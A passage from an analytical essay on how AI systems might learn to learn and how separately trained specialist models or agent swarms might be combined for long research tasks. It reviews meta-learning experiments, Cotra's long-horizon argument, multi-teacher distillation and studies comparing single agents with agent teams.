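But the three-attempt figures are pass@3 scores, which can rise even when a model learns nothing from its failures. If every Minesweeper board were equally hard and LaMer's attempts were independent, a 44.1% success rate would grow to about 83% within three attempts, more than the 74.4% it achieved. Real boards differ in difficulty, so this is an upper limit on what repetition could do. Still, part of LaMer's advantage may come simply from trying different things. Jiang and colleagues found that its attempts were more varied than those of GiGPO's model,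 which tended to repeat itself. This variety is useful in itself because ordinary RL often makes a model lose rare solutions.

A test that varied what the model kept in memory gives better evidence of learning from mistakes. When the memory held only records of earlier attempts, without the model's reflections on them, success on Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. On Minesweeper it fell by about five points, and on WebShop it hardly changed. Keeping only the reflections worked best in all three. A short account of what went wrong therefore seems more useful than a full transcript, at least for a model this small.

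Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the objective to reward improvement. The reward for each attempt is its score minus the score of the attempt before. Without discounting, these differences add up to the score of the final attempt:

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

The model can therefore use its early attempts entirely for exploration. With this objective, testing slot machine B on the first pull would carry no penalty. The objective suits problems where failed drafts matter little and only the finished work counts, but it would be dangerous for a robot or a medical trial, where an early failure can do real harm.

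MAGE also used a model with 4 billion parameters and trained it with three attempts per task. MAGE solved all the WebShop tasks within its allowed attempts, while GiGPO solved 79.7%. On Sokoban, MAGE reached 77.3% and GiGPO 71.9%. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, MAGE reached 91.4% and GiGPO 88.3%. In tic-tac-toe against a program that searches ahead, MAGE scored 67.2% and GiGPO 41.4%. Both reached the theoretical maximum at Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker.

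MAGE's scores are also pass@k. It succeeded on 66.4% of first attempts at WebShop and reached 100% by the fifth. Five independent attempts with a 66.4% chance each would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the model was learning from its mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also ran LaMer and got a less favourable result than Jiang and colleagues had reported. LaMer solved 70.3% of WebShop tasks and 68.8% of Sokoban puzzles, fewer than GiGPO on both. Jiang and colleagues had turned off the model's extended reasoning while it acted, but Yang and colleagues left it on. The benefit of LaMer's objective may depend on such settings, and each group had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals'.

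### Games the model had never played

The cross-episode study by Lin and colleagues is a better test of learning because it kept whole games out of training. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack. The model plays each game three times with the same hidden settings, keeps the full record in view and gets one point for every win. It isn't told to reflect. After 100 updates, the researchers tested it on a maze and on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence.

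They compared it with a model that had trained on the same five games with ordinary RL. The table gives the success rates on the third attempt for the version with 8 billion parameters:

| Unseen game | Before training | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt, while the ordinary model's soon levelled off or fell. An average success rate doesn't automatically rise with repetition, so this measure avoids much of the problem with LaMer's and MAGE's scores. In one maze, ORBIT's model failed twice, wrote down which routes it had tried, and then reached the goal by a new one.

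ORBIT's advantage seems to come more from using information than from exploring more widely. After failing once, it visited an average of 4.69 new places on its second attempt, only slightly more than the model trained with ordinary RL (4.11). The untrained model visited 1.64.

A 14-billion-parameter version roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 across the two games. Increasing the model's size mostly improved its later attempts, while its first attempt improved only a little and could get worse. So a bigger model may learn better during the task, as well as know more at the start. This is encouraging for developers who want to scale up the method, but the evidence comes from three model sizes and two games.

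Of the two test games, Mastermind is more like the training games than the maze is. It has much the same structure as Wordle, a training game in which the player guesses a hidden word and gets feedback on each guess. ORBIT's lead over ordinary RL was 38 percentage points in Mastermind and 10 in the maze. Two games can't establish a trend, but the difference fits the idea that a learned way of learning works best on problems similar to those in training.

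### Learning the learning rule

Developers can also use the outer loop to improve the algorithm that updates a network's weights. People wrote the policy-gradient formula and its variants by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper, notes that finding the existing update rules took years of manual work, and proposes learning both what an agent should predict and how it should use those predictions to improve.

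Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) extended this approach at DeepMind and published the results in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their system, DiscoRL, searches over update rules that a neural network can represent. It works as follows:

1. A *meta-network* takes an agent's predictions and rewards, and produces the targets that the agent should learn from. It starts with random weights, so its first update rule is useless.
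2. Many agents play different games and use this shared rule to update themselves.
3. The system measures how well the agents do and calculates how to change the meta-network so that they would do better.
4. It repeats the process until the rule trains agents quickly and well.

Agents normally predict quantities chosen by researchers, such as the value of an action. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions with no preset meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some of these predictions came to signal large upcoming rewards or how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

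The team first developed a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, that were not part of the search. For a second rule, Disco103, it added those collections to the search. It tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which it had not used to develop either rule. The rules worked well even though these games have very different observations and actions from Atari. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that it improved as they added more varied games to the search.

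A rule that works across such different games may transfer more widely than one agent's knowledge of a single game. But each new agent still starts from scratch and needs a long training run to learn a game. So DiscoRL makes training more efficient but doesn't produce an agent that can learn a game in minutes. A learned update rule could do the outer-loop training for a model that adapts in context.

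Searching for the rule also takes a lot of computation. The team built software to run hundreds of agents in parallel and used several techniques to reduce the computation and memory needed to calculate the meta-network's updates. The search also depended on games that need little computation and keep score automatically.

It isn't yet clear which search method is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* Language models can also search for algorithms by proposing them as ordinary code. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, a language model suggests changes to an algorithm, software tests them on games, and the model refines the best versions. This has produced a new method for games with hidden information, such as poker, that outperformed existing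 methods on standard benchmarks.

A language model starts with what people have written about algorithms, while DiscoRL's meta-network starts with random numbers, so the language model should propose fewer bad candidates. People can also read the code it writes and check why it works. But the system still has to test each candidate on real learning problems, so a search for a better way to learn biology would need a quick test of how well an algorithm learns biology.

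### When meta-learning pays for itself

The outer loop uses many tries of its own, so meta-learning saves effort only if the developer has enough new tasks to use it on. Suppose that the outer loop costs M, an ordinary learner costs s per task, and the meta-trained learner costs f per task, where f is less than s. Learning N new tasks costs Ns in the ordinary way and M + Nf with meta-learning. Meta-learning is cheaper if

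N > M / (s − f)

As an invented example, suppose the outer loop takes 1,000,000 episodes, an ordinary learner needs 10,000 episodes per task and the meta-trained learner needs 100. Then M / (s − f) is 1,000,000 / 9,900, or just over 101, so meta-learning starts to save episodes with the 102nd task. If the outer loop took a billion episodes, the savings would start only after more than 101,000 tasks.

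This calculation holds only if every new task is close enough to the training tasks for fast learning to work. If it works on only a share q of them, the developer wastes 100 episodes on each of the others finding out that it has failed, then trains a model in the ordinary way. The average saving per task falls from s − f to qs − f. If q is 10%, the saving is 900 episodes and the break-even point rises to just over 1,111 tasks. If q is 1%, the saving is zero, so meta-learning never recovers the episodes used in the outer loop, however many tasks there are.

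Counting episodes can also understate the benefit of meta-learning, because some episodes cost far more than others. If a simulated experiment costs one cent and a real one costs $1,000, a million simulated experiments cost $10,000, while reducing the real experiments needed from 10,000 to 100 saves $9.9 million on the first task. Meta-learning is most attractive when a system can learn how to learn where trials are cheap and then use that skill where they are expensive. OpenAI's robot hand is a small example. For a laboratory science, the simulated problems would have to teach habits that also work on real ones, such as choosing controls and noticing implausibly good results.

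For language models, meta-learning can require little extra computation. LaMer used no more attempts in training than ordinary RL, but it took about twice as long, because the model has to finish one attempt before it can use the lessons in the next, while ordinary RL can run all its attempts at once. If each attempt were a month-long project, a trial of three attempts would take three months, and waiting would be a bigger problem than computation.

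### Cotra's argument for long horizons

Cotra's 2020 report treats meta-learning as the most likely reason that training a transformative model could have a very long horizon. Her argument runs as follows:

1. To transform the economy, a model would have to learn new jobs or new areas of science about as efficiently as a person does, because its training data couldn't cover everything in advance.
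2. The algorithms that people have written for training neural networks are much less efficient than human learning. By her estimate, GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that depends on language.
3. Researchers had used these algorithms for decades without a dramatic improvement in efficiency, so they probably won't write one that matches people. They will have to use them to train a model that has its own, better way of learning.
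4. To tell which of two models learns better, the training process has to watch them learn. Evolution made such comparisons over whole generations, which lasted months or years. That is a natural first guess for the horizon.

In her formula for training computation, a horizon of months or years multiplies the total enormously. She added that the true horizon could be much shorter.

The link between evolution and training seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection gets very little information from an animal's life, mainly how many offspring it left. A training algorithm can measure learning much sooner. In pretraining, the error on each word depends partly on how well the model has used the words before it, so feedback about learning is constant. In ORBIT, the feedback comes after three short games. The length of an animal generation is therefore a poor guide to how long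 a developer has to wait for feedback.

How long evolution took to find something is also a poor guide to how long people will need. Birds evolved control of flight over millions of generations, but engineers learned to control aeroplanes without repeating that process. A similar shortcut may exist for learning. DiscoRL supports this idea a little, because it improved on rules that people wrote, but it is hard to say how strong that support is when reaching human efficiency would take a far bigger improvement.

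Cotra's argument is stronger without the comparison with evolution. Some parts of learning can be judged only after a long time. A scientist may need months to discover that a research programme was badly chosen, and a model that has only practised learning short games has had no feedback on such judgements. Duan and colleagues' results support this concern, since their outer loop did worse relative to human-designed methods as trials grew longer. Training on short trials avoids the difficulty of training on long ones, but the model then has to extend what it learned to longer trials.

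Two results make it more plausible that training over a short horizon is enough, but they don't show that it is. MAGE trained on three attempts and kept solving more tasks when given more attempts, although repetition may explain part of this. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is more impressive. In 2020, Cotra could not point to a strong demonstration of a system that had learned to learn something that takes a person several minutes, such as a new video game. Models can now do that in small games, but going from minutes to months is still a very large step.

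### How far the skill transfers

Most tests of meta-learning change one or two features of the task and keep the rest the same. The easiest change is a new example of the same problem, such as another set of slot machines. Some tests make the problem harder. LaMer and ordinary RL both got worse when Sokoban had more boxes or Minesweeper had more mines, but at the hardest settings LaMer was still ahead by 10 percentage points in Sokoban and 5 in Minesweeper. MAGE trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and solved 46.1% of those with three.

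Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on new kinds of household chore in ALFWorld. The model had practised finding and placing objects, examining them in the light, and cleaning and heating them. When it had to cool an object, it succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL. On chores with two objects, it succeeded in 50.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for ordinary RL. These are large gains, but cooling an object in a fridge is much like heating one in a microwave, and the researchers claim transfer only to harder versions of the same environment and to fairly similar domains.

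MAGE also adapted to some new opponents. It played a stronger, almost unbeatable version of its tic-tac-toe opponent, drawing 81.2% of the games at first and all of them by the last episode. Training against a variety of opponents helped it adapt. A model trained against a single opponent did slightly better against that opponent but took longer to draw every game against the stronger version.

The unseen games in ORBIT and the new environments in DiscoRL are further from the training tasks. But all of these tasks are short and have a clear result, and the agent can try again under the same rules. ORBIT's model had a context window of about 32,000 tokens, which limited the researchers to three attempts per game. Mechanize estimates that a single attempt at a large programming task may soon take half a million tokens. LaMer succeeded with reflections alone, which suggests that a model could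 get around this limit by carrying forward a page of notes instead of a full record. In a research project, though, the model would have to know which details to write down before it knew what had gone wrong.

No published experiment in this line of work has trained a model on repeated attempts at research and then tested it in a new field. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to criticism of a study's design by adding caveats instead of changing the design. A cross-episode reward could still correct this habit, because a model that ignored the reviews of its first paper would do badly on the second.

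In a serious trial, a model might write three papers on each of 1,000 research questions. At Kirgis and colleagues' $1,200 per run and two days of expert review per paper, the 3,000 papers would cost roughly $3.6 million in model fees, plus the cost of processors, and take about 27 person-years to review. A large AI company could afford this, and could then test the model on questions from a field left out of its training. If the third paper in the new field was reliably much better than the first, and the gap was larger than for a model trained on single papers, the model would have learned something general about how to do research. A thousand questions may be too few to teach that, since ORBIT used 512 versions of each training game, and games are far simpler than research.

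## Combining systems trained on separate tasks

Even a model that learns quickly needs to practise on some whole research projects, which are expensive. A developer might avoid most of them by training specialist models on cheap tasks, such as programming or searching the literature, and then combining the specialists for projects that are too expensive to train on directly. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2021. If each try at a short task costs a dollar, a million tries at each of four short tasks would cost $4 million, while a million research runs like those of Kirgis and colleagues would cost $1.2 billion in model fees. But the developer saves this money only if the combined specialists can do whole projects well.

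### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a future built this way. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. In the slides for a talk that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explains that research and development produces systems that perform tasks, or *services*, and is itself "a bunch of tasks to automate". As services take over more of these tasks, technology improves faster and new services arrive sooner. In his picture, no single system has to be able to do everything, because the process as a whole can develop a service for any new task.

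*The Wealth of Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for today's AI agents. Tens of thousands of independent developers would supply millions of agents that use one another's abilities, so improving one agent would help the rest. This fits Karnofsky's idea that each specialist could develop around its own market.

The main objection is that combining tasks is itself a skill. A good scientist notices when a failed experiment casts doubt on the paper that inspired it, and goes back to reread the paper. Systems trained separately to read papers and run experiments may never have practised this. Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, takes his model seriously but is sceptical of many of its conclusions.

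Coordination could be another service, but it would also have to be trained. If each training trial takes a whole research project, the developer faces the same expensive trials as before. The proposal therefore depends on whether a system that learns to coordinate short projects can then coordinate long ones. The earlier experiments on combining skills inside one model are moderately encouraging, since models that had practised short combinations could often manage longer ones.

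### A project in four stages

Suppose one specialist reads the literature, a second writes the code, a third runs the experiment and a fourth writes the paper, and each does its stage correctly 90% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the project succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each of the three handovers also goes right only 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If the specialists all fail on the same hard projects instead of failing independently, and every handover goes right, 90% of projects succeed.

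Now add a checker that examines each stage. It never rejects correct work, and when it finds an error the specialist makes one fresh attempt. If the checker catches a share c of the errors, a stage ends up right with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × c × 0.9

| Share of errors caught | Each stage right | Whole project right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 80% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 89% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% |

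This takes little extra effort, because a checker that catches 80% of errors sends back only 8% of the work. But the table's figures hold only if the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If a specialist failed because the problem was too hard for it, and its second attempt succeeds only half the time, the 89% becomes 78%. A checker built from the same model as the specialist may have the same blind spots, in which case c will be lowest for the errors that most need catching.

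Ord has proposed a model of this kind for tasks of different lengths. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarises it as a constant rate of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete about a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks (*Agent Economics*, 2026).

Splitting a four-hour task among four equally good agents doesn't improve the 6% chance of success, but a reliable check after every hour does, because only the failed part has to be repeated. Without the checks, a developer needs 16 attempts on average to get one success, which is 64 hours of work if failed attempts run to the end. With them, each one-hour part takes two attempts on average, so the total is eight hours. A single agent that could save its progress after each check, as Go-Explore did in Montezuma's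 Revenge, would gain just as much. A team of specialists therefore has an advantage only if it does the parts better or makes them easier to check.

### Putting the specialists into one model

One way to avoid handovers is to train a single network to do what all the specialists do. Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Policy Distillation* (2015). They trained separate networks on Atari games, then trained one network to copy their actions. This single network did better than one that had learned the games together by RL.

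Learning many tasks together is hard partly because of *interference*, in which an update that helps with one task makes the network worse at another. *Distral* (Teh and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by training a specialist policy for each task and, at the same time, a shared policy that learned what the specialists had in common. A penalty kept each specialist close to the shared policy, so behavior that worked in one task could help with the others.

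Developers of open language models have revived the idea. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, DeepSeek trained specialist models from one base model in areas such as mathematics, programming and search. The final model then learned by imitating solutions that the specialists wrote. It performed slightly worse than the specialists, but DeepSeek reported that a further round of RL on a mixture of tasks closed the gap.

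The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a weakness of training a student to imitate specialists' finished solutions. Those solutions don't include the situations that the student's own mistakes will lead it into, so the student gets no guidance on what to do there, and its mistakes compound.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash used a method that avoids this, and many developers have since adopted it. It is called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, where "on-policy" means that the training uses the student's own outputs. It works roughly as follows:

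1. The developer makes several copies of one model and trains each in its own area, usually ending with RL. These copies become the teachers.
2. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
3. The prompt's subject determines which teacher scores the answer. The teacher doesn't write anything. It calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens at that point.
4. The update makes tokens that the teacher favours more likely and the others less likely.

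In a common version, each token's score is

log q − log p

where p is the probability the student gave the token and q is the probability the teacher gives it. If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is about +1.1. If the teacher gives it only 2%, the score is about −2.3. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, much as AlphaZero's network got a correction for every move.

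*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven such teachers. At this stage its developers turned off the automatic checks on answers, so the student learned only from the teachers' scores. Solar Open 2 has twelve teachers, for skills that range from mathematics and search to safety and knowing when not to answer. Because only one teacher scores each answer, adding teachers doesn't increase the computation spent on scoring. Memory is a bigger problem. Twelve models with 250 billion parameters each don't fit on the processors at once, so the system keeps one there and swaps in the others as needed.

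The method also makes development easier to organise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines just two experts, one for reasoning and work as an agent, and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Its developers could train and test each expert separately before combining them.

### Losses from interference

Training specialists separately postpones conflicts between tasks but doesn't always remove them. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reasons for separate training. If RL covers all areas together, their updates may compete, and if it covers one area after another, the result can depend on the order. Updates can compete again when one student model learns from all the specialists.

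*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found a clear case of interference in Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. A student model taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The scores for instruction-following were several times more spread out than those for mathematics, so they dominated the updates. Scaling each area's scores by their measured spread helped, mainly by weakening the instruction-following feedback. Fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well. This kind of interference is therefore fairly easy to fix once a developer notices it.

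How a specialist was trained can also affect how well its skill transfers to a student model. In an experiment with five areas, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained by RL, but had difficulty learning from tool-use and medical teachers trained by imitation, possibly because imitation had moved those teachers further from the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) finds that a teacher's guidance is harder to use when the teacher and student agree little on the most likely next tokens.

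A remedy is to bring the student closer to the teachers before distillation starts. Since all the specialists begin as copies of one model, a developer can add up what each of them learned:

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ αᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model's parameters, θᵢ is specialist i's parameters, and αᵢ is how much of that specialist's change to include. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists this way, then uses the same five as teachers. Each specialist led in its own area and trailed in the others. In *No Pain, More Gain*, students that started from a merged model could perform worse at first than students that started by imitating the teachers' solutions, but finish better.

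*Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) points out another source of waste. A student may solve a teacher's problems as well as the teacher does while choosing quite different tokens, and training it to match the teacher's choices then achieves little. The paper's method compares how well the two solve problems and trains the student hardest where it still does worse.

These papers mostly compare different ways of distilling. They give much less evidence about whether distilling specialists works better than one long RL run on all the tasks with the same total computation. The Atari result favours distillation, but it is too old and too small to settle the question for language models.

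A more basic limitation for research is also that each prompt has one teacher, chosen by subject, so no teacher shows the student how to do work that needs several subjects at once. A student with coding and statistics skills in the same network may learn to combine them more easily than two separate systems would. But unless one of the teachers was trained to carry out whole studies, the student will have to learn this through its own trial and error.

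### Teams at equal computation

The other way to combine systems is to keep them separate and let them exchange messages and results. Ten agents usually use far more computation than one, so a fair comparison has to give the single agent a similar amount.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with groups on questions that require a chain of several facts. They start from a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality. Processing a message can't add information about its source, so an agent that reads another agent's summary can't have more information about the original material than an agent that read all of it. A single agent should therefore do at least as well as a group if it makes perfect use of what it reads. Their experiments on three families of models largely supported this. *PACE*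 (2026), which pools results from many studies, gives the figures. Groups were ahead by 7.7 percentage points with only 100 tokens of thinking, which cut the single agent off before it finished reasoning. They were 1.2 points behind with 500 tokens and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind with 1,000 to 10,000.

The pooled results in *PACE* are similar. In 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking, groups trailed by 1.2 points on average. In 360 comparisons with repeated sampling from a single model, they trailed by 5.1 points and were ahead in only 24%.

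*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At comparable computation, letting agents debate scored 1.3 points higher than taking the most common of several independent answers, and passing the agents' answers through further layers of models scored 2.7 points higher than that same baseline. *PACE* notes that the study read these comparisons off curves and did not match the computation for each question exactly, so small differences deserve some caution.

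Prompts and roles may need tuning before a team works well. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a tuned team, with a planner and other roles, to a single agent with a tuned prompt. Tuning improved the single agent by 9.7 points and the team by 11.2, a difference well within chance. The team tied with the single agent at 73.9% when it was allowed two to three times as much computation.

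These averages combine results that differ by kind of work. *PACE* cites an experiment in which teams did better at looking up financial information, which agents can do in parallel, and worse at software and planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before. *WybeCoder* (2026) found that software can also suit a team if it can be divided into pieces that a computer can check. Its agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. When agents worked in sequence, it was better after about 22 calls to the model to start a second independent attempt than to continue the first. When the system split the proof into smaller goals, extra computation on a single attempt remained worthwhile until about 1,200 calls.

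Many of these teams use one model in several roles, so they are better evidence about coordination than about specialisation. A mathematician and a biologist can help each other more than two copies of the same mathematician can, and the same may be true of separately trained models. But a system whose models communicate only through messages will still lose some information.

### How swarms scale

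The most obvious benefit of using hundreds or thousands of agents is speed. *Agensh* (2026) had groups of agents recreate large pieces of software in six hours. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. The average gain was about 2.4 percentage points per doubling up to 128 agents and 1.4 per doubling after that. All had the same time limit but not the same amount of computation, so a single agent with far more time might have caught up.

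In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the largest gain, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but groups of ten or thirty caught up when they had more time.

Ord examined this pattern in a September 2026 essay, *Swarm scaling*, using a measure economists apply to teams of people. If N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, λ describes how well the task divides. A λ of 1 means twice as many agents finish in half the time. At a lower λ, the agents get in each other's way, so economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Understanding AI quotes his estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is close to estimates for human teams.

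| Agents | Speed if λ is 0.5 | Speed if λ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 5 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times |

At these rates, 10,000 agents together do between 16 and 100 times as much work as one agent would need for the same result. A developer may gladly accept that much extra work when an answer this week is worth more than an answer in a few years.

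A single agent can only reason for so long before its context fills up, though. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold about a million tokens in context before it must compress its earlier work. Ord guesses that longer reasoning brings smaller gains beyond that point, so adding agents may become competitive with running one agent for longer. But if each agent fills most of its own context, it can't read the others' work in full either.

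Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more pessimistic. He thinks swarms mostly make models faster, and that their gains on harder problems shrink quickly or stop. He also notes that, per researcher, OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens but run only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weak evidence about swarms, because researchers use tokens for many things besides launching experiments, but it suggests that much more agent activity can produce only a little more research.

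### Learning to coordinate

Experience with swarms of AI agents supports the objection that separately trained systems need training to work together. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, told interviewers that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains models in some environments with other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and shared goals. Brown called this kind of behaviour "a very difficult thing to train".

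Newer models can still coordinate badly. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation. Four of them spent 11 minutes putting one agent in charge of a single piece of fertiliser.

But coordination does seem learnable. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, trained a model to split up a task, delegate the pieces and reconcile the results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains agents with rewards for what the group achieves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design how agents are organised, but in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* he says he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too.

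Training of this kind makes the proposal more practical but also changes it, because the developer has to let the specialists practise together rather than just connect them once they are finished. A group reward also brings back the credit-assignment problem, since the group has to work out which agent's contribution mattered as well as which step.

### A task that none of the parts had practised

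There is no well-documented case in which combining separately trained specialist systems clearly enabled them to complete a difficult task that none of them had practised.

The most impressive candidate is the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Naam, about 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run. Nobody could have trained them on the solution, because none existed. But Brown gives most of the credit to the unreleased model behind the agents and less than 10% to their working together. *Avalon-M1* reports that researchers also did some of the coordination by choosing which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems, and using OpenAI's Codex agent to carry insights between groups.

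OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, and Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000. If Ord's range applied to this swarm, one agent would have needed between one and six years to do what the swarm did in 88 hours. In that case, the swarm made the run practical, but it did not necessarily do anything that a single agent couldn't have done given enough time.

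A paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, gives more direct evidence that a team can do something new. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and that only the team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Much AI research is like this because experiments produce scores within hours or days. But choosing a research question produces no such score, so a team that shares a wrong idea of what is worth studying has no intermediate test to reveal the mistake.
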